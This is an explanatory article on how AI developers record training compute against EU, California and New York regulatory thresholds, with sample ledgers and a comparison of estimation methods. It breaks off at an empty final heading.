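# Compute ledgers and planned-compute alerts for tracking regulatory training-compute thresholds

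## Compute thresholds and the records they call for

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model, above which legal requirements apply to the model or its developer. The European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into law. In the EU, for example, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company that trains models near a threshold therefore has to know how much computation each model has used and how much more its planned training will add.

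A compute ledger is a developer's dated record of the computation spent on a model and on the models it derives from, with the method and uncertainty of each entry. A planned-compute alert is an internal warning sent when recorded plus planned computation is expected to approach or cross a threshold. Both names are descriptive rather than legal terms.

### Counting operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP counts the total number of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the compute that a task uses to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, FLOP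 per second is the car's speed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the EU's main threshold, would take about 53,000 such chips a week, or 10,000 of them a little over five weeks. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning 40 per cent of peak speed, the 10,000 chips would need about thirteen weeks.

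This arithmetic adjusts a model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training exposes the model to data and changes the parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Training has two phases. Pre-training is the first and largest run, and gives the model its general knowledge from a big, varied dataset. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on smaller, more specialised datasets, and reinforcement learning, in which feedback on the model's own attempts guides the changes. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it also uses compute. Over time, inference for a popular model can use more compute than training did, but the thresholds concern training.

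For some years, a record of the pre-training run covered nearly all of a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 per cent of pre-training compute and, excluding one small robotics model, at no more than about 14 per cent in the cases they knew of. A year later, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20 per cent of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training. That is only one model, and few companies publish such figures, but it suggests that ending the record at pre-training is risky for anyone close to a threshold.

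### Why legislators chose compute

A regulator that wants to examine a risky model before its release needs a measure that is available early. Capability tests require a trained model and user counts require a released one, but developers can estimate training compute in advance from how many chips they have budgeted and for how many weeks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret who has duties under the EU's AI Act, build on this. They cite a recital of the Act stating that developers allocate compute up front and so can know, before training ends, whether a model will cross the threshold.

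Training compute also reflects both model size and the amount of training data, since it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. It tracks cost too, and because training a leading model costs millions of dollars, a high threshold excludes academics and small firms. Heim and Koessler argue that the measure is fairly hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

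The best-established relation between training compute and a model's performance is that, as pre-training compute grows, a language model's mistakes in predicting the next piece of text decline in a regular way. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do, which is what regulators care about. During the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

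The relation between training compute and capability also changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget would. If that rate held for three years, a given number of FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that required sixteen times as many at the start, so a fixed threshold would correspond to increasingly capable models. Post-training further weakens the relation because, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, with a small fraction of the operations.

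Researchers disagree about whether all this disqualifies compute as a proxy for risk. In a 2024 paper, Hooker questions the proxy and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only select models for a closer look, and should not by itself settle which safeguards a model needs. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, concede that the correlation has weakened but still rate compute the best measure available before deployment.

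### The thresholds and their status

The table gives the position in December 2026. In each case the duty or presumption begins above the figure, not at it.

| Rule | Figure | What it marks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Published July 2025; not binding |
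| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, hence a "model with systemic risk" | In force; figure unchanged |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model" | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Covered models, as in California | Enacted; amended version takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
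| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government, security of model weights, sharing of safety-test results | Revoked |

President Biden's order of October 2023, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, was the first of these. President Trump revoked it on entering office, but California used the same figure in SB 53, which its governor signed on 29 September 2025. LegiScan's bill record, *CA SB53* (2025), lists the law as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. California counts "integer or floating-point operations" and the EU counts only floating-point ones, but this makes little practical difference while most training uses floating-point arithmetic.

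New York's RAISE Act originally set a narrower test, requiring both 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million, but the final version adopted California's definition of covered models, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither the figure for Illinois nor the bill's status is confirmed, so a developer should read the bill before planning around the Illinois row.

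The EU figure is the most likely to change. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for the Commission to amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technology makes that necessary. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25, and no later delegated act appears to have changed it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted that month, postponed other parts of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review reported.

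Pressure to change the threshold has nevertheless grown. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 because the current figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in MLex's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the Commission had made no commitment. Records should therefore give the number of FLOP, not just "below threshold", because the number will still be usable if the law changes.

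A developer should not assume that the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds gives it much time. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a frontier developer would go from the EU threshold to California's in about a year and a half.

Compute alone does not settle every case. The European Commission set its 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models at the compute typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. But under its guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission may also designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk. Some duties in California and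 New York also depend on revenue. They apply to a "large frontier developer", which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as one with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue in the preceding year. The California legislature's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), leave open the possibility of wider coverage by acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

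### What the record has to answer

The Commission's guidelines come closest to an official description of a ledger and an alert. Under them, a developer should estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the developer should still closely monitor "actual and expected compute usage" during training and for the rest of the model's life. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

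A record for tracking a compute threshold has to show how much compute the developer has used, how much it will use, and which earlier compute counts towards the total. An invented ledger for a small family of models shows how these interact. Model A-2, in the last line, starts from the weights of Model A.

| Date | Model | Activity | FLOP | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Model A | Generating synthetic training data | 8.0 × 10^23 | Size of generating model and amount of text |
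| 30 March 2026 | Model A | Pre-training | 7.8 × 10^24 | Chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation |
| 20 April 2026 | Model A | Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^23 | Model size and amount of data |
| 15 May 2026 | Model A | Reinforcement learning | 7.0 × 10^23 | Chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation |
| February 2027 (planned) | Model A-2 | Further reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^24 | Forecast from reserved chips |

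The four completed activities add up to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU threshold. The run planned for February would raise the total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. An alert should therefore go out as soon as someone enters the plan, while the developer can still shrink the run or prepare a notification to the Commission.

That result depends on the January entry, which covers the compute spent generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Without that entry, the forecast drops to 9.8 × 10^24, below the line. Whether the entry counts is a legal question, so the developer's engineers cannot resolve it by measuring more carefully. They also cannot resolve it later if nobody recorded the January figure. It is sensible to log each activity on its own line, including those that may not count, and apply each jurisdiction's rule afterwards.

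The method column matters because there is no standard way to measure training compute, as Heim and Koessler (and, separately, Erben and colleagues) observe, so a number alone is hard for others to interpret. When a model meets the EU threshold, the Commission expects the notification to give the estimate to two significant figures (here 1.1 × 10^25) and describe how the developer arrived at it. A full ledger would also have a column for uncertainty. In the sample, if the pre-training entry were too low by a tenth of its value, the shortfall would be 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the 6 × 10^23 FLOP of headroom left before the February run, so Model A would already have crossed the threshold in May.

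## What the laws and guidelines count as training compute

In the sample ledger, the reinforcement learning planned for February takes the model over the EU threshold only if the 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP spent on generating synthetic data counts. The Commission's guidelines count that compute, provided the data are not public. They also settle most of the other entries a developer is likely to make, though a few remain open to interpretation. The American state laws give much less detail.

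### Recital 111 and the Commission's rule

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies the 10^25 FLOP threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but does not list what that amount includes. The closest thing to a list is recital 111, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they do not create duties of their own.

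In Annex A.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters always counts. The Commission considers a complete list of what counts impossible because training methods vary so much and change so quickly.

The Commission expects developers to keep counting compute after they release a model, although the words "prior to deployment" might suggest that counting stops at release. It treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that releases a model in March and gives it more reinforcement learning in September should therefore add the September compute to the same total.

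The guidelines date from 18 July 2025, and the European Commission's publication page showed no revised version on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from summer 2026, gives the guidelines two different dates in 2026, but its description matches the 2025 text, so it is poor evidence of a new edition. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it warns that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. A developer should check for a later version before relying on an exclusion, and record in the ledger which version it applied.

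### What goes in and what stays out

The table sets out how Annex A.1 treats each activity when a developer works out the cumulative total.

| Activity | Counts? | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Updating parameters, in any phase of training | Yes | Contributes directly to the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the developer throws away |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | They become part of the model |
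| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | May look the same as any other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and value functions | No | None given |
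| Recomputing activations | No | Only saves memory |

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the parent or teacher. A reward model scores the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and a value function estimates how well an unfinished attempt is likely to turn out. Activations are the intermediate results a model produces as it processes data. They are used again during training to calculate how to change the parameters. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and recalculate them later. The recalculation does not count as training compute, even though the chips perform it.

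The rule on discarded samples has the largest effect on the compute total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer counts the compute for generating all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

Erben and colleagues use the common approximation that running a language model takes two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes six. As a rough example, suppose that the generating model is the same size as the one in training, all samples are equally long, and 10 of 100 samples are kept. Generating all 100 then takes 200 units of compute, and training once on the 10 takes 60. A developer that counted only the generation of the 10 kept samples would record 20 units for generation instead of 200.

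If a developer tests a way of generating data, decides that it does not work and discards all the results, none of that compute counts. While the job is running, it may look exactly like a successful one, and whether its compute counts depends on what the developer later does with the data. The practical solution is to log the job's full compute when it runs and add the outcome afterwards.

The exclusions for parent models and reward models cover only the compute used to train them. When a parent model generates private training text for a smaller model, that text is synthetic data, and the compute used to generate it counts. The annex does not mention the compute used to run a reward model. The general rule suggests that it counts too, because the reward model's scores help improve the main model, and a cautious developer would include it.

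The exclusion for public data has no exception for a developer that publishes its own synthetic dataset and then trains on it. The Commission excludes public data because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the internet, but a developer knows which data it generated itself. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept a dataset published just to lower the compute total, so deleting the dataset's ledger entry would be unwise.

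### Two totals for two tests

The guidelines count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates as "training compute" for an ordinary general-purpose model, but they count the cumulative amount for a model with systemic risk and when deciding whether a model belongs in that class. The 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models therefore counts less of a model's compute than the 10^25 FLOP test for systemic risk.

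If a developer spends 9 × 10^22 FLOP on training a small language model and 3 × 10^22 FLOP on generating private synthetic data for it, the cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The model does not meet the 10^23 test, because the updates account for only 9 × 10^22 FLOP. A ledger with only a cumulative column would wrongly show that it does. If the ledger had only an updates column, it would leave out the synthetic data and could wrongly show a model just over 10^25 FLOP as below that threshold.

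The next table extends the invented ledger for Model A. It splits the reinforcement learning entry in two and adds work that the earlier version left out.

| Activity | FLOP spent | Updates only | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | 8.0 × 10^23 | 0 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Pre-training | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
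| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 5.0 × 10^23 | Unclear | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating parameters | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Training a reward model | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 2.0 × 10^22 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploratory runs | 9.0 × 10^23 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.04 × 10^25 | 8.1 or 8.6 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 |

Model A has used more than 10^25 FLOP in all, but its cumulative total under the guidelines is below the threshold because some of that compute is excluded. The developer would need records to support the exclusions if the Commission asked.

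Reinforcement learning is the hardest entry to classify. Generating the model's attempts at a task clearly contributes to its capabilities, so it belongs in the cumulative total. The guidelines do not specify whether it also contributes "directly" to the updates. The answer does not affect Model A, which is far above 10^23 FLOP on either reading, but it could determine the status of a small model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

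### A different rule from outside experts

In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed another test for what counts as training compute. Under this test, computation from a doubtful technique counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They call the test inclusion by default, although in practice it leaves out a good deal of compute that the Commission includes.

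Erben and colleagues test it first on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched possible continuations to find a better move than its neural network had first suggested, and the network then trained on the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training about 10^11, so a count limited to the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. They include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to AlphaGo Zero as it stood at that moment, and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

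The other test case is Tülu 405B, a language model from the research organisation AllenAI, which published unusually full details of its training. One stage used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The process ran as follows:

1. AllenAI collected a set of prompts and generated answers to them, using both outside models and its own partly trained model.
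2. Another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated the answers for usefulness.
3. AllenAI used the ratings to form pairs of useful and less useful answers.
4. Its own model, frozen at that point, calculated how probable it found each answer.
5. The model in training made the same calculation, and the training software compared the two sets of probabilities and updated the parameters.

Erben and colleagues leave out the first three steps because another developer could reuse the prompts, answers and ratings. They count the last two, which are specific to this model. The compute involved was only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training, but this stage raised the model's average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Under the Commission's rule, generating the answers in the first step would also count if the data were private, including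 any answers that were not used in a pair.

The experts' approach and the Commission's differ mainly on reusable synthetic data. The experts recommend excluding it, though they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. For Model A, their rule gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP now and 9.8 × 10^24 after the February run, both below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's rule gives 1.06 × 10^25.

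The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, whereas Erben and colleagues would include it when the auxiliary model and the main model learn from each other. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor operations that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asked for them. The Commission has no such exemption and allows only a 30 per cent margin of error for the overall estimate. The study does not represent the Commission's position, so a developer that followed it could underreport its compute.

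### The dispute over synthetic data

Erben and colleagues leave synthetic data out for several reasons. A developer can store generated text and use it for many models, which makes it more like a dataset than a step in training one model. It is also hard to tell from a dataset which parts a model wrote, or which model wrote them. The number of rejected samples varies from project to project, so the same finished example may have taken very different amounts of compute to produce. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers for training, was made with 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute.

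Industry also objected. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, responded to the draft guidelines in 2025 and asked the Commission to remove the requirement. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute used to generate the parts that do is "technically infeasible".

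The final rule largely avoids this problem because developers do not have to isolate the compute for the data they use. If a developer generates a dataset and uses a fifth of it, the compute for the discarded four-fifths also counts. The developer therefore needs only the total for the job, which it can estimate from the chips and hours used, as it would for a training run. The submission itself accepts that developers will have to track training compute for other purposes under the Act, such as calculating energy use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the technical documentation developers must keep for the authorities covers both computational resources and energy consumption.

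The objection is more convincing when the data come from someone else. The Commission's test is whether the data are public, regardless of who generated them, so private data bought from a supplier appear to count. The buyer may not know how many samples the supplier rejected. A developer that pays to use another company's model has a similar problem, because it knows what it was charged but can't see the hardware that ran the model. It can ask for figures in the contract or make an estimate, but it can't measure the compute directly.

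The guidelines also do not specify whether a developer that trains three models on one private dataset should split the compute used to generate it among them. Read literally, they count the full amount toward each model's total. Recording it this way in the ledger is safer, although it counts the same operations three times across the company.

### Counting pre-training only

The 2024 argument for counting only pre-training was that later stages used little compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 per cent of pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues reach a similar result for Meta's Llama 3 405B. Meta reported about 9,000 fine-tuning steps, and Erben and colleagues assume roughly 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example. This gives 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or just under 1 per cent of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP spent on pre-training. For a model like this, leaving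 out fine-tuning saves some record-keeping and almost never changes whether the model crosses a legal threshold.

Reinforcement learning weakens the case for counting only pre-training. If post-training makes up a share *s* of total compute, a model whose pre-training used between (1 − *s*) × 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP is over the 10^25 threshold, but a count of pre-training alone would put it below. The range starts at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a share of 1 per cent, at 8 × 10^24 for the 20 per cent estimated for DeepSeek's R1, and would start at 5 × 10^24 if post-training took half the total.

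It is hard to establish how far the share has grown since R1. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies building specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. They also said that a year earlier they would probably not have predicted such a large shift towards post-training. Recital 111 names fine-tuning, and California's total includes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so neither law allows developers to count only pre-training.

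The growth of reinforcement learning also makes it harder to exclude synthetic data. Suppose a developer has its model write ten answers to each question, trains the model on the best one, then repeats the process with the improved model. Under the experts' rule, the fact that another company could reuse the answers is a reason to exclude the compute used to generate them, but their dependence on the model's current state is a reason to include it. The Commission's rule counts that compute either way, as long as the data stay private. This requires more logging but leaves less room for argument about how to classify the work.

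### The case for counting more

Some researchers think even the Commission's approach leaves out too much. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute a developer uses to create a model, including compute for training a teacher model, selecting training data, and training versions the developer later abandons. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending in 2024 that developers count only the final model's own training and exclude abandoned versions and recomputed activations. In their view, such exclusions let a developer move much of its work into categories that do not count.

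Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which had a reported development cost of under $6 million. They say that the model owed much of its ability to distillation from the more powerful R1, and that the reported cost left out R1's training. The Commission's exclusion for parent models allows the same kind of gap. A developer could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and use it to produce a capable smaller model whose total stays below 10^25. The teacher's compute would still count in the teacher's ledger, but if the developer kept the teacher for internal use, customers might see only the smaller model. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which offers some protection.

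However, counting everything makes it hard to say where a project begins. Researchers may develop a technique for one model and use it in five others, and Casper and colleagues accept that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. Counting all of Model A's compute, 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, would put it over the EU threshold, mostly because of exploratory runs that may have helped later models just as much.

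They would make two exceptions. One is for open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. To prevent abuse, they suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the same developer released within, say, the six months before the project started. This clause would close most of the gap in the Commission's exclusion for public synthetic data.

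The other exception is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues worry that counting this work would discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose any such exemption because safety training and capability training are hard to tell apart, and the same technique can serve both. The Commission takes a middle position, excluding safety tests but counting safety fine-tuning, which changes the parameters. The disincentive is probably small for most models. If all of a model's fine-tuning uses about 1 per cent of its compute, the safety part will rarely push the model over a threshold.

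The remaining principles cover reporting and thresholds. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, but only with an itemised report that outsiders can audit and that justifies each estimate and exemption. They also recommend updating the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, and setting separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that crossing either one triggers the duties. New York's original bill instead required a model to exceed both. The itemised report is the most useful idea for a company designing its own ledger, whether or not it accepts the broader count, because an item marked "excluded" with a reason is much easier to defend than a missing one.

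### The American state laws

California and New York share a definition that is closer to a list of training stages. Orrick's summary of it does not mention synthetic data, which recital 111 does, and includes no exclusions like the Commission's for evaluations, failed experiments or parent models.

Synthetic data generation could therefore be outside the American total, but a developer should not assume so. The more natural reading is that generating attempts during reinforcement learning counts, because it is part of the reinforcement learning process, even if generating text before training does not.

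These gaps matter only near 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer uses 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and another 7 × 10^24 on private synthetic data. The model is far above the EU threshold either way, but it crosses the California and New York threshold only if the compute for synthetic data counts, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26. The developer should calculate both totals and get legal advice on the wording of the statutes before treating the lower one as final.

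## Two ways to estimate training compute, and how far they agree

A developer can fill in most lines of a compute ledger with one of two calculations. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. The other multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training data. The European Commission's guidelines accept either, or any other method that is accurate enough. The choice matters mainly for models near a threshold, where the two results can fall on opposite sides of it.

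### Counting chips and hours

The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which each have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the run mixes types of chip, H is the weighted average of their peak speeds.

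Job logs and datasheets supply the first three quantities. Utilisation is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models, because parts of a chip often sit idle while data arrive from memory or an earlier calculation finishes. A bad guess can therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of up to three. Near a threshold, even a small change in assumed utilisation can matter. Another of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, again at an assumed 50 per cent. The formula gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. At 45 per cent it would give 9.7 × 10^22.

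### Counting parameters and tokens

The architecture-based formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes a model makes over each token.

In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token from the text so far. Nearly all of this work is multiplying numbers by parameters and adding the results. Each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations.

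The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error in that prediction. For each layer of the model, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The software uses the second result to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each result takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6.

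The breakdown is useful when a developer does only part of this work. Generating text needs only forward passes, which take 2 operations. Training with frozen (unchanged) parameters takes 4, because the software can skip the calculation for those parameters but must still pass the error back through them. LoRA, for example, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Someone who put only the added parameters into 6PD might record 1 per cent of the compute of ordinary fine-tuning, when the true figure is about two-thirds. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses a higher default of 85 per cent.

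D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) includes enough figures to try both formulas. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

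The architecture-based estimate for pre-training is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware-based estimate multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours (about 10 billion chip-seconds) by the H800's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and by an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent. The result is 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth more than 6PD gives. A small part of that gap comes from the extra stages, since the pre-training hours alone give 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

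However, DeepSeek ran most of the model's large matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. If we use the datasheet's 8-bit peak and keep the same 40 per cent, the estimate for the same training run rises to 7.9 × 10^24.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, reports a utilisation of 38.94 per cent on 2,048 chips, calculated against the 16-bit peak. That corresponds to 385 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, or about 19 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Both peaks give 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training if each is multiplied by its own utilisation figure. It is a mistake to multiply the 8-bit peak by a typical 16-bit utilisation.

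Zhao and colleagues also put the cost of training at about 250 billion operations per token, for text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, this is again 3.7 × 10^24. The match looks like strong confirmation, but the two figures come from the same count. Engineers usually calculate utilisation like this:

U = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (N × H)

Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels N and H and leaves operations per token × tokens per second × seconds, which equals operations per token × tokens. If the engineers took 6P as the operations per token, the result is 6PD, regardless of how many operations the chips performed. The hardware method adds independent evidence only when the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as counters on the chips or experience with similar runs.

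The same paper reports a utilisation of 43.73 per cent for the same run. This figure is higher only because the engineers counted attention differently. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. A language model only looks at earlier tokens, so half of the possible comparisons are unnecessary. The higher figure includes all of the comparisons, while the lower one includes only the necessary half. Counting them all gives a total of about 280 billion operations per token.

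*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a looser check that does not depend on DeepSeek's utilisation figures. It uses general scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the number of hours that DeepSeek reported.

| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6PD with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 250 billion operations per token (half of attention) | 3.7 × 10^24 |
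| 280 billion operations per token (all of attention) | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training hours, 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| All hours, 40% of 16-bit peak | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| All hours, 40% of 8-bit peak | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 6PD with all 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The estimates in the first five rows are within about 25 per cent of each other, and the last two rows show mistaken calculations. The 8-bit mistake does not put DeepSeek-V3 over the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it would put a model with twice the chip-hours over it. That model's estimate would be 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP with the right peak and 1.6 × 10^25 with the wrong one. The mistake in the last row puts DeepSeek-V3 itself at six times the threshold.

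### A comparison of 23 models

Erben and colleagues compare the two methods across 23 models whose developers disclosed the necessary details, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R² is 0.897, so one set of estimates accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in the other.

R² will be high even when individual pairs of estimates are far apart if some models in a sample used thousands of times more compute than others, because almost any sensible method will rank those models correctly. The standard deviation is more useful to a developer near a threshold. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, some pairs must differ by more than a factor of two, because ratios between 1 and 2 that average 1.4 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5. The spread is wider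 than in an earlier study, also from Epoch AI, which Erben and colleagues cite as finding at most a twofold difference.

The comparison also can't show which method is more accurate, since nobody has an exact compute count for any of these models. Some of the agreement may be circular, if developers calculated their utilisation from the number of parameters. A developer that publishes its chip-hours, utilisation, model size and token count has probably kept better records than most.

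### Averaging the estimates

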